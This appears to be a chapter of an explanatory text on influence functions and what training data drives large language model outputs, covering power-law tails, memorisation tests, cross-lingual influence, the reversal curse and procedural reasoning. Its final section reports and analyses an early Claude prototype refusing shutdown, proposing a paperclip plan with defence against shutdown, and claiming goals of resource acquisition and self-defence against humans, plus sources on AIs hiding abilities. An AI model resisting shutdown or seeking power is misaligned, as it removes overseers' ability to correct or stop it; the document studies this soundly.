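where $x_{\min}$ is the score at which the tail begins. If $\alpha$ is 2.3, about 40 per cent as many sequences reach twice a given score, and this ratio is the same all the way up. Under a normal distribution, the numbers would drop faster and faster, and very high scores would hardly ever occur. (The 2023 paper prints the exponent as $-\alpha$, but its statements about the variance are correct only for the version above.)

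The fitted values of $\alpha$ included 2.1 for a query about making paperclips, 2.28 for the shutdown dialogue and 2.57 for the question about water. A power law with $\alpha$ below 3 has infinite variance, so a few extreme scores dominate any sample and larger scans keep finding higher ones. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries, including the water query, so that query's exponent means little. A third query was at the threshold for rejection.

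For the 22-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues also measured how much of the total positive influence came from the top 1 per cent of sequences. The share was between 12 and 52 per cent, depending on the query, compared with 1 per cent if every sequence had equal influence. The measure is crude because it leaves out negative scores. Many sequences may raise or lower the completion's probability almost at random, with effects that largely cancel. Counting only the positive scores overstates their combined importance, so they suspect that the true concentration is higher.

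Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, claims that a small fraction of the training data makes up most of the influence. If that fraction is taken as 1 per cent, the claim is true only of the most concentrated queries. In a scan of 5 million sequences, 1 per cent is 50,000 sequences, so even the most concentrated query draws on far more than a handful of passages.

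### Scores below 1

An influence score estimates how much a completion's log-probability would change if the training data contained one more copy of a sequence. A score of 0.126 therefore corresponds to a 13 per cent rise in the completion's probability ($e^{0.126} = 1.13$), and a score of 0.015 to a 1.5 per cent rise. These conversions assume that the estimates have the right scale, which the correlation tests against the PBRF did not check.

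For the eight queries on the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and no sequence scored above 1. Grosse and colleagues consider these scores small. For comparison, a completion with probability $p$ carries $-\ln p$ nats of information, so a 100-token reply carries 69 nats if the model gives each token a probability of one half. One more copy of a sequence that scores 0.126 would supply less than 0.2 per cent of that. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these answers from the combined contributions of many examples.

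A low influence score doesn't rule out copying. The log-probability of a completion can't rise above zero, so if a model already gives a memorized sentence a probability of 0.99, another copy of the sentence can add only about 0.01 nats. For example, one query paired the prompt "Happy families are all alike;" with the rest of Tolstoy's opening sentence, which the model has surely memorized. The most influential sequence was a book review that quotes the sentence in full, yet it scored only 0.009. To tell a memorized passage from a new combination of ideas, we have to read the top sequences.

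### The test for copying

Grosse and colleagues used the Tolstoy sentence and five other famous passages as a positive control, a test on cases where the right answer is known. The others came from the Gettysburg Address, Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, *Hamlet*, the *Rubáiyát* of Omar Khayyam and a proverb about the birds of sorrow. Each prompt was the beginning of a passage, and the completion was its continuation. They scanned unfiltered training data, so the selection of candidates did not favor text that shared words with the passages.

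The top sequences always contained the passage. For the famous quotations, all of the top 100 sequences had nearly identical text for all four models. The highest score for the Gettysburg Address was 0.452, which would raise the probability of the completion by 57 per cent. It came from a religious text that reproduced the entire speech.

They then looked for the same pattern in ordinary replies from the AI assistant. They relied on the TF-IDF filter because a copied passage would usually share many words with its source, even after heavy rewording. They examined many replies and found no clear case in which the model had copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a whole paragraph. No single sequence dominated the influence on any reply.

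The control shows that the method finds well-known passages, which probably occur many times in any large sample of web text. None of the six controls tested a passage that occurs only once, which a scan of a sample would usually miss. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorized text in subtler ways that they couldn't detect. Their conclusion that typical replies don't come from direct copying seems right to me for the replies they examined, but they reached it by reading examples and give no error rate.

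### From shared words to shared ideas

The most consistent pattern in the scans was that influential sequences became more abstract as the models grew. Three queries illustrate this. In the first, a user tells the assistant that its separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness could trade favors, and the assistant refuses because this would start "a race to the bottom". The second is a school word problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The third is a fragment of a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. Grosse and colleagues replaced its variable names with single letters so that the names would not hint at what the code does.

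| Query | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Score | Influential text, 52 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between modules | An online comment about parody that contains "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | An article on designing objectives for AI agents, with a cleaning robot as its example | 0.126 |
| Natalia's clips | A legal document about an elevator accident and the clips that should have secured the car | 0.411 | An explanation of averages that counts the friends of four girls | 0.081 |
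| Binary search | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | A binary search written in Java, with ordinary variable names | 0.015 |

The same pattern appeared with a joke, in which a user persuaded the assistant to give false answers and it replied that Justin Bieber was prime minister of Canada and had made Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model, the top 50 sequences all contained keywords from the reply, such as the band's name. For the largest, they included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. The contrast was smaller for simple facts. When the query was how inflation is measured, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer, the Consumer Price Index.

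Matches on surface wording are therefore typical of the smallest model only for the more complex queries, and they aren't typical of the largest model in the study.

The table does not always show the top result. For the clips problem, Grosse and colleagues skipped five sequences for the smallest model that only repeated tokens such as "add". For the largest model they showed the second sequence, because the first solved a less similar trigonometry problem. The Java program was third on its list, after some Python code with if-else statements and a sorting program. The difference between the models is one of degree, since the sequences skipped for the largest model are still relevant and the smallest model's top 100 for the binary search contain real code.

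Part of the difference may also come from the replies, which were written by an assistant larger than any of the four models. The smallest model probably gives their wording a much lower probability. A token's gradient generally grows as the model's probability for it falls, so an unexpected word such as "Nickelback" could dominate the query's gradient and bring up training texts that merely share the word. This would also help to explain why the smallest model has much higher scores, including one of 2.57 for the joke, which multiplies the reply's probability by 13. Testing this explanation would require replies that each model had written itself.

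### Where in the network the influence falls

Influence was spread about evenly across the layers on average, but individual queries had distinctive patterns. In the 52-billion-parameter model, influence on memorized quotations and simple facts was mostly in the upper layers, closest to the output. For word problems, code and translation, it was mostly in the middle layers. Influence on role-play was also concentrated in the middle, with some at both ends. The smallest model had roughly similar patterns, except that its math and code queries had no clear pattern.

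Grosse and colleagues then computed influence using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the inflation query, the top sequence for the upper third was an article about India's Consumer Price Index, and the one for the lower third reported the latest figures for the American index. The top sequence for the middle third described other economic measures, such as consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal spending, without mentioning the index. In general, the middle layers gave the most abstract matches, while the lower and upper layers gave matches that shared words with the completion.

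This suggests that the outer layers process wording and the middle layers themes, but the evidence is limited. To save computation, the study reranked only the 10,000 sequences that scored highest across the whole network, so it could have missed a sequence that mattered to only one third of the layers. The split by layer also depends on EK-FAC's treatment of layers as separate. The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the exact share of any layer.

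### What the crowdworkers saw

The relevance judgments so far came from the researchers who built the method. To get other opinions, they hired crowdworkers through Surge AI, a data-labeling company. The workers read six of the most influential sequences for each of seven queries at several model sizes, summarized each sequence and described how it related to the query. They found a majority of the sequences relevant.

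This check was weak because the instructions encouraged the workers to find a link. They said that the texts came from a chatbot's training data, that experiments suggested an influence, and that some connections might be subtle. Grosse and colleagues write that the workers knew nothing else about the experiment. The workers could answer that a text was irrelevant, and sometimes did, but they had no randomly chosen sequences to compare with, so we don't know how often they would have found a connection by chance.

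Their comments are still informative for one query, which asks where a bullet goes if someone fires it straight up with no gravity or air resistance. For the largest model, five of the six sequences were about physics, one of which nearly gave the answer. The sixth was about light in photography, and the only connection the worker could suggest was that photographers take "shots". For the 6.4-billion-parameter model, the list included an article about Bitcoin and two rowing-machine articles that often use the word "resistance".

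The smallest model did better. Its top sequence was a conversation with Stephen Hawking, real or imagined, that contained the user's question word for word, and others covered orbits, inertia and firing a gun in space. Some of these sequences may be ones the researchers had marked as suspicious, but relevance clearly didn't rise steadily with model size on this query. The trend toward abstraction is convincing between the smallest and largest models on the harder queries, but less clear for the sizes in between.

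### Questions that share a procedure

A single word problem can't show how a model reasons in general, because a document might match it by accident. A better test is whether the same documents influence the model's answers to many questions that need the same method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ran this test with EK-FAC in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data.

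Ruis and colleagues gave each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries. The reasoning queries came in two sets of 20, and all the queries in a set needed the same procedure with different numbers. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as $(7-4)\times 7$, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points, $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$. They used only tasks on which the model got at least 80 per cent of test questions right, and they scored the whole written solution, including the intermediate steps. The factual queries asked, for example, for the tallest mountain in the world or the year the Beinecke Library opened, and were chosen so that each model answered half of them correctly.

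They scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens, sampled from throughout pretraining. As in the 2023 scans, they treated the attention weights as fixed. The base models were bad at following instructions, so the answers and query gradients came from fine-tuned versions, while the document gradients and curvature came from the base models. Because of this further approximation, the scores ignore anything the models learned from the fine-tuning data. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the number of nats in the completion.

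Their main result comes from correlating the influence scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of queries. Two slope questions with different numbers tended to have the same influential documents, and in three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one query strongly predicted its influence on another. The correlation was highest for the slope questions on the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions, and pairs of reasoning questions from different tasks, had little or no correlation. We would expect this if the models had learned a method from documents that use it, since such documents help with any numbers.

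Ruis and colleagues support this with very small p-values, but these add little to the evidence from the size of the correlations and the contrast between the groups. With 5 million documents, a correlation of only 0.0025 would give a p-value of about $4\times10^{-8}$, the upper limit they report for the related queries. They also describe p-values of about 0.004 as a significant absence of correlation, although a small p-value is evidence against zero correlation.

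The control experiment is more persuasive. Two slope questions look alike, so their shared format alone could have produced the correlation. To test this, they repeated the entire scan with queries that resembled the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. After looking at individual pairs, they judged that the format of the written steps caused some of the correlation and the procedure caused most of it.

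### Answers and methods in the top documents

Ruis and colleagues also checked whether the answers themselves were in the top 500 documents for each query, the top 0.01 per cent. To reduce noise, they first divided each document's score by the size of its gradient. They searched the top 100 for keywords and read the matches. They then had Command R+, a more capable model, look for the answer in all 500, and checked its findings by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as present if its steps were in separate documents. For the slope questions, they looked in the top 100 for documents that explain the calculation or implement it in code.

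| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope queries with the method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Appearances of the slope method across those lists | 38 | 51 |

The figure of 7.4 per cent is odd, because the paper reports finding a reasoning answer only twice, which would be 5 per cent of 40 queries. Either figure is far below the percentages for factual questions. The factual percentages may be too low, because half of the factual completions were wrong and documents that support a wrong answer need not contain the right one. The larger model's lower figure is probably due to its more obscure questions.

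All the appearances of the slope method come from only 20 different documents. Seven were programs, including a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line, and 13 gave the formula in mathematical notation. The smaller model's lists included 18 of them and the larger model's included 8. So the same few documents came up repeatedly across questions, which fits the correlation result.

An answer's absence from the top 500 documents is informative only if the answer occurs elsewhere in the sample. In a random part of the 5 million documents, Ruis and colleagues found solution steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries outside the top 500, and a full answer for one. This is good evidence that the smaller model doesn't do arithmetic by looking up results. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three steps in total. The answers to these questions may hardly occur in the sample,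 so their absence from the top 500 is much weaker evidence against lookup.

A typical document had less influence per nat on reasoning queries than on factual ones, and its influence varied less between queries, especially on the larger model. Ruis and colleagues read this as a sign that the models draw on a broader set of documents when reasoning. But on the larger model, influence was also slightly more concentrated among the top-ranked documents for reasoning queries, which suggests the opposite. They note that this could be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated query was unrelated to that query.

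Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were also about ten times as common at the top of the reasoning lists as in the training data, and other code was about twice as common. Code was similarly overrepresented in the lists of documents that made the solutions less likely. Code clearly has a strong effect on these answers, but the scans don't establish that adding more of it would help.

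A score also predicts a change in log-probability, which is not the same as a change in accuracy. To test whether the two are connected, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension, then repeated the fine-tuning without the most influential documents. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity. This supports using EK-FAC scores to study accuracy, at least within a fine-tuning set. They couldn't run the equivalent test on pretraining data, so nobody has checked whether a Command R model trained without those 20 slope documents would be worse at slopes.

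### The unread part of the corpus

Both studies scored a sample of the pretraining text. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens from a trillion-token corpus would have a 1 in 400 chance of including a document that occurs once. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead reason by relying on rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely because the documents they found are relevant, the correlations are strong, and the control queries behave differently. It would also be strange for a model to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. These are good reasons, but they show more clearly that procedural documents matter than that nothing else does.

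The power law makes sampling a bigger problem for claims about the highest scores. With $\alpha$ at 2.3, the highest score grows roughly as the number of sequences raised to the power $1/1.3$, so a scan ten times as large should find a top score about six times as high. If the power law holds that far, some sequences in the full corpus could score above 1 even though none of the 5 million sampled sequences did.

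A second bottleneck is that people can read only a small share of the documents. The top 500 of 5 million are one in 10,000, and for the least concentrated query on the 22-billion-parameter model, 88 per cent of the positive influence came from outside the top 1 per cent. If a model learned a skill a little at a time from hundreds of thousands of texts, no single text would stand out, and a reader would see only the few that happened to score highest. The correlations that Ruis and colleagues computed avoid this problem because they use every score and don't require anyone to decide what a document is about.

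## Influence after translation and reordering

A corpus scan can rank only the text it includes, and the top-ranked passages differ in topic, wording, length and format all at once. To find out which difference matters, we can change one thing about the query or the training sequence and recompute the influence. The training sequence doesn't have to come from the corpus, because the formula estimates the effect of adding it to the training data. Grosse and colleagues used this method to test whether influence persists when the language or word order changes.

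These tests take little compute because they involve no retraining. Scoring an edited training sequence requires only its gradient, and scoring an edited query requires a new IHVP, which EK-FAC approximates efficiently. Checking these edits by retraining would require a new pretraining run for each version.

### English sources for Korean and Turkish answers

Grosse and colleagues tested influence across languages with two English queries, the dialogue in which an assistant objects to being shut down and the statement that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen. For each of their four models, they took the ten most influential English sequences for each query. They then translated the queries by hand into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English sequences against the translations.

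In the 810-million-parameter model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew gradually with model size. This suggests that larger models store some of what they learn in a form shared by several languages.

The test is very small, with two queries, two languages and ten sequences per query for each model. The results appear only as shading in a chart, so we can't say what fraction of the influence remained after translation. The chart covers only the top ten sequences, so it doesn't show whether an unrelated English passage would have scored lower on the Korean reply.

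At least two things could explain the growth with model size. The smallest model's top sequences for the shutdown query mostly shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". A Korean reply doesn't contain those words, so the near-zero scores may come from the same reliance on shared wording. The smallest model may also have known little Korean or Turkish, in which case the gradient of a Korean reply would mostly concern basic spelling and grammar, which English text can't teach. Separating these explanations would require knowing how well each model writes the two languages.

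*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) studies when a multilingual model translates a word and when it merely copies it. Its attribution method, ExPLAIND, adds up influence over checkpoints from the whole training run, whereas the 2023 test used only the finished model. The paper also creates artificial data by mixing parallel text (the same content in two languages) into real training batches to simulate its effect. The hypothesis is that parallel text encourages translation. This doesn't address whether an English passage about water helps a model answer in Korean, so the 2023 result still rests on its twenty sequences per model.

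### Invented facts in two orders

A pattern in the scans prompted the word-order test. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", in which only the name counts towards the score, the top sequences consistently contained a phrase like "first President of the United States" before the name. This held for the larger models too, even when the wording varied a lot.

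The pattern could have come from the corpus, since people may write the phrase first more often. Grosse and colleagues therefore wrote their own training sequences about two invented facts, which the model couldn't already know. One was that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and the other was that gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium. Real facts gave similar patterns.

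| Change to the training sentence | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning, name still after the description | Stays high |
| Name removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Lower |
| Replaced with an unrelated sentence | Near zero |
| Name moved in front of the description | Much lower |
| Name in front, description removed | As low as with the description still there |

The table shows results for the Astrobia sentences, and the gleem sentences followed the same pattern. In the last two rows, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" still had some influence on the query, but deleting the presidency from the sentence made essentially no difference. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, and the model had learned nothing about the relation that it could use in the other direction.

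Training text that contains the name "Zorald Pfaff" can have influence even if it never mentions Astrobia. The name spans several tokens, and the query scores all of them. Once the model has produced the beginning of the name, it can finish it without knowing anything about Astrobia, and it can learn to do this from any text that contains the name.

The same effect appeared in translation. One query was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. The 100 most influential sequences for this query were mostly English statements followed by Mandarin translations. When Grosse and colleagues swapped the two languages within these sequences, influence fell by at least a factor of ten, and some of the remaining influence may have been noise.

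The paper shows one example in full, a set of sentences about a singer's career in which each English sentence comes just before its Mandarin translation. It scored 0.116 on the 52-billion-parameter model. With each Mandarin sentence first, it scored 0.030, and the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. The drop from 0.116 to 0.030 is about fourfold, less than the tenfold drop reported for the whole set. But if we subtract 0.020 from both scores as the contribution of the Mandarin text alone, the drop is from 0.096 to 0.010, or about tenfold.

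The translation test has a selection effect. Its sequences ranked at the top because their original form scored so well, so almost any edit would probably lower their scores. A fairer version would also take sequences with Mandarin first and check whether putting the English first raises their influence. The Astrobia and gleem sentences don't have this problem, because no scan selected them. I think they are the better evidence, even though they cover only two facts.

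### Reading in lower layers, predicting in upper ones

Grosse and colleagues propose a mechanism for the effect. A transformer processes the tokens in its context from the bottom layers up, building increasingly abstract representations, and forms its detailed prediction of the next token in the top layers. So when the model reads "The first President of the United States was" and predicts "George Washington", the lower layers represent the office and the upper layers represent Washington. When a sentence begins with "George Washington", the lower layers represent Washington instead. The layers don't share weights, so an update to what the lower layers represent about Washington doesn't directly change what the upper layers can predict about him.

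The influence formula also shows why order matters within one layer. Each gradient is a sum over tokens of products of an input vector $\mathbf{a}$ and an output gradient $\mathbf{g}$, here taken for the log-probability of the real text. Using K-FAC's curvature and ignoring damping, the layer's contribution to the influence is

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{t}\big(\mathbf{a}_s^\top\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{a}_t\big)\big(\mathbf{g}_s^\top\mathbf{S}^{-1}\mathbf{g}_t\big),$$

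where $s$ runs over positions in the query and $t$ over positions in the training sequence. The factor with $\mathbf{a}$ measures how similar the layer's inputs are at the two positions. The factor with $\mathbf{g}$ measures whether both predictions need the same change in the layer's output. A pair of positions adds much to the score only if both factors are large.

When the training sentence has the same order as the query, both texts have a position where the model has just processed the words about Astrobia's presidency and must predict "Zorald". When the order is reversed, the model processes the name first and must predict the presidency, so neither the inputs nor the predictions match those of the query. With EK-FAC's eigenvalues, the influence score doesn't factor exactly into an input term and a prediction term, but a close match in both inputs and predictions still raises it.

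Because the formula measures influence this way, the effect could come from the estimate rather than the model. Grosse and colleagues stress that their experiments concern influence functions, not the full training procedure. The scores describe small changes around the final weights, so a model might still learn to reverse facts through some nonlinear process during training. The scores also leave out any change to the attention weights. Testing whether models have the same limitation requires training them.

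### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran that experiment independently at about the same time in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One group of facts always gave the name first, and another always gave the description first. Each group had 30 facts, each in 30 paraphrases. A third group gave its facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

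The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, then answered new questions about the facts. When the description had come first in training, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description for a name 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name had come first, it gave the right description for a name 50.0 per cent of the time and the right name for a description 0 per cent of the time.

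The log-probability of the correct answer can rise long before the model gives that answer, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in 12 fine-tuning runs across four sizes of GPT-3, and in 11 of the runs the correct name had a slightly lower average log-probability. This agrees with the Astrobia result, in which the reversed fact had no influence beyond that of the name itself.

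"The Reversal Curse" also partly answers the worry about local estimates. In the tuning runs on the smallest model, training made ten passes over the data, so the model saw each fact 300 times, far more than the single extra copy that an influence score describes. The curse still appeared, and it persisted with different training settings, Llama models, a question-and-answer format and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents. The paper also cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who found the same failure in models that they trained from scratch. A low influence score for a passage that gives a fact in the opposite order is therefore probably correct, even if a person would call that passage a source for the answer.

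Berglund and colleagues actually trained models, but on short synthetic documents and mostly through fine-tuning. The influence scores cover realistic pretraining, but they depend on several approximations and on private models that outsiders can't check.

Evidence from ordinary knowledge is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but didn't name him as her son. However, nobody outside OpenAI knew which orders of these facts its training data contained, and the test used only parents that GPT-4 had already named when given the child, which favors the child-to-parent direction. GPT-4's fine-tuning may also have discouraged answers about private individuals, although Llama models without such fine-tuning showed the same gap.

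The reversal curse applies to knowledge stored in the weights. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt instead, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it almost perfectly.

### What the training has to predict

Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation similar to the one from the influence experiments. An update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. But the update depends only on how well the model predicts B from A, so it doesn't train the model to store information about A with B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also starts from this asymmetry. Masked diffusion models don't learn by predicting text strictly from left to right.

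Changing the training objective reduces the reversal curse, as expected if the direction of prediction is the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, compared with zero for Llama. The paper's new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) kept the usual objective but trained on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, leaving names and other chosen phrases intact. They argue that more ordinary data won't solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that even the whole internet may contain them in only one order.

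*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) is the most direct test of the cause, comparing standard next-token training with two methods that hide parts of a sentence. One uses a masked language model, which fills in a gap from the words on both sides. The other keeps a left-to-right model but puts a copy of the sentence with a gap in front of the complete sentence. In every dataset, most or many facts appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared only as "A > B", and the models had to produce A from B.

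| Test facts reversed correctly | Masked language model | Left-to-right model with masked copies | Either method, if A is never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic facts, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Standard training stayed near zero, even on the symbolic facts, where the training data included 19,800 facts in both directions and only 200 in one. The last column shows that the masking methods work only if training sometimes requires the model to predict A. The two middle columns aren't directly comparable on the last two datasets, because the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the other was Gemma 3, with 4 billion.

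Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, claim to avoid the curse without reversed data or a new objective. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples and added sentences that seem to carry no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy on questions like "The wife of Bob is?" rose from zero to about 50 per cent. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work.

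This fits the masking result better than it first appears. In the sentence that worked, Alice is the answer to a question about a wife, and a model that works out who Alice's husband is has nearly answered the reversed question. The method is also fragile, with accuracy falling from almost 100 per cent when each name was a one-token number to about 10 per cent for three-token names. The model also tended to learn to repeat the name it had just read, which would make Bob his own wife.

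### One fact or two

A model might reverse facts more easily if it used the same representation of a person for reading and predicting. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested this by replacing each name with a single unit that had its own learned vector. They trained standard transformers on facts in both directions for one set of entities and in one direction for another set, then tested the missing direction. The correct answer had a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (1 means always first), and a single layer was enough to achieve this.

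Wang and Sun attribute the curse partly to the model representing entities with ordinary names in its lower layers when it reads them and in its upper layers when it predicts them. This is close to the 2023 mechanism. But their success doesn't fit easily with the near-zero result for standard training on symbolic facts. They used 4,000 to 160,000 entities, compared with 1,000 in that test, and trained for three million steps, which may explain some of the difference.

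Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found cases where fine-tuning generalized to reversals that were part of a larger structure of knowledge. In general, though, models generalized more flexibly from facts in the prompt. To address this, Lampinen and Chaudhry had a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt and added them to the fine-tuning data.

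Even a model that passes the reversal test may not have connected the two directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations inside the MLP layers, which the 2023 influence scores also cover. For both masking methods, the activations for "A > B" and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish a fact and its reverse from two separate facts. For the left-to-right model, it confused reversals with unrelated facts, and for the masked model, mainly with other facts about the same subject. They conclude that both models store the two directions as separate entries, though a linear test could miss a more complicated link.

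## Training text behind answers that resist shutdown

In one dialogue that Grosse and colleagues studied in 2023, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant declines, saying that it enjoys living and "would prefer to continue existing and learning". In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse explained that the assistant was an early prototype of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He didn't think this prototype could prevent its own shutdown. He worried that a stated wish to keep running could affect later steps in a system that is able to act, because whatever a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from.

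How to prevent answers that resist shutdown depends on why the model gives them. If it learned them from stories about machines, changing those stories in the training data might change the answers. If the model has goals and infers that shutdown would keep it from achieving them, changing the stories would probably help much less.

### The sequences behind the refusal

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result of the open scan, which used no word filter, was a scene from the science fiction novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. The computer Hal learns that its crew must leave, while a crew member who suspects that Hal is lonely keeps a hand near the cutoff switch. The second result of the open scan describes a man dying of thirst in a desert, too weak to crawl away from a snake, and doesn't involve AI. Grosse and colleagues also published the top result from the candidates that TF-IDF had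 selected for sharing words with the query, a dialogue between the body, brain, bowels and depression of a person with several chronic illnesses who is still sure of getting through the day.

In the printed passage, Hal is sorry that the crew can't stay and asks for some of the reasons. Grosse and colleagues describe him as pleading with them to stay, which is stronger than the text. In his talk, Grosse pointed out that Hal isn't trying to prevent a shutdown here.

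The top ten entries from the 52-billion-parameter model are mixed. Besides Hal, three feature a machine that talks: a chatbot's stock replies about having no fear, a home assistant that freezes its owner's bank cards for his own good, and a machine from space that declines to store a copy of an online commenter's memory. Besides the man in the desert, two more concern survival or consent, one in which an alien considers whether to let humans live and one arguing that the state can't use a person's body without permission. The remaining three have no obvious connection to the query: a story about geometric shapes, a criticism of an American intelligence report on jihadists, and a dispute over an unpaid truck.

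None of the ten passages shows a machine refusing to be switched off, so the reply doesn't retell any of them. This fits the claim that large models generalize abstractly, but it also means that the shared theme of survival is partly the reader's interpretation. Some words still match even at this size, since the alien's question contains the phrase "continue existing" and Hal's first line begins with "I enjoy". But these English sequences also influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the dialogue. According to Grosse, their influence on the translations at 52 billion parameters was as strong as on the original, so shared English words can't be the whole explanation.

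The ten training sequences with the most influence on the 810-million-parameter model's answer all share phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", "as long as" or "I understand", and the influence falls mostly on those phrases. Their subjects are unrelated to shutdown and include bishops in colonial America, an Israeli coalition government, arsenic in the wells of Bangladesh and CBD oil for dogs.

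### Paperclips and superintelligence

In two other dialogues, the assistant talked like a dangerous AI. In the first, the user asks for a good plan to produce many paperclips and suggests thinking like a superintelligent agent with a goal. The assistant proposes to acquire resources, build a huge automated factory, defend it against attempts to shut down production, and continue until resources run out. This closely follows the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, about an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal at everyone's expense.

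The smallest model's top sequence for this query was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times (score 0.910). The largest model's top five included an essay about a computer game in which the player turns the universe into paperclips, a passage on how an advanced AI might hide its abilities until it could protect itself (score 0.075), and an explanation of why AIs with very different goals would all try to gain resources and power. The other two were an excerpt from Bostrom's argument that we may live in a simulation and an interview about abolishing suffering. Neither mentions paperclips, so the model may link the answer to a group of writers and their concerns as well as to the scenario itself. Consistent with this, Grosse compared the top 20 to posts on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, and said that many mentioned the paperclip maximizer.

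In the second dialogue, the user asks the assistant what its goals are. It replies that it wants to become superintelligent, gather as many resources as possible and defend itself against humans and other hostile agents. The smallest model's top sequence (0.229) came from a page about a server for the video game Minecraft, where players gather resources and defend themselves against hostile players. The largest model's top sequence (0.088) was an article explaining that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead.

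Grosse and colleagues report that this early assistant played a misaligned AI in many situations, although it often added that the idea was unrealistic or unethical.

### Imitation or planning

The model could produce these answers in many ways. At one extreme, it might stitch together phrases from its training text without regard to their meaning. At the other, it might simulate a character in psychological detail or plan how to achieve that character's goals. In between, it might have learned how certain kinds of characters usually behave in certain situations without understanding why.

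Grosse and colleagues argue for something close to the middle option. As with the assistant's other replies, they found no nearly identical sentences in the training data, so the model probably wasn't copying text. The top sequences were mostly stories about humanlike machines and articles about how a dangerous AI would act. If the paperclip plan had come from real planning, they would have expected some of the top sequences to be about complex plans, but none were. Since imitation explains the answers, they see no need to assume anything more sophisticated.

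They call this weak evidence against planning and don't rule planning out. A general ability to plan might draw slightly on so many texts that none reached the top of the list. Texts that show a method can reach the top, since code and formulas for the slope of a line came up repeatedly in the scans of the Command R models. But the slope formula is short and people write it in much the same way, while planning has no such standard form.

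The articles about AI risk are also ambiguous evidence. The passage about the coffee robot describes how machines behave and explains why, so a model could draw on it either to repeat a familiar claim about AI or because it had learned the reasoning and could apply it to itself. The stapler test is more informative. Grosse said in his talk that the model didn't produce the extreme plan when asked the same question about staplers. An agent that reasoned from its goal to resources and self-defense should reach the same plan for either product, whereas a model that imitates what people have written would respond to the word "paperclips". Grosse gave no numbers, but this is the clearest evidence from 2023 against planning.

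The scanned models were pretrained and smaller than the one behind the assistant, so the results don't explain why the finished assistant gave this reply instead of another. Each sequence also has little effect, and even the passage that scored 0.075 would make the paperclip answer only about 8 per cent more likely.

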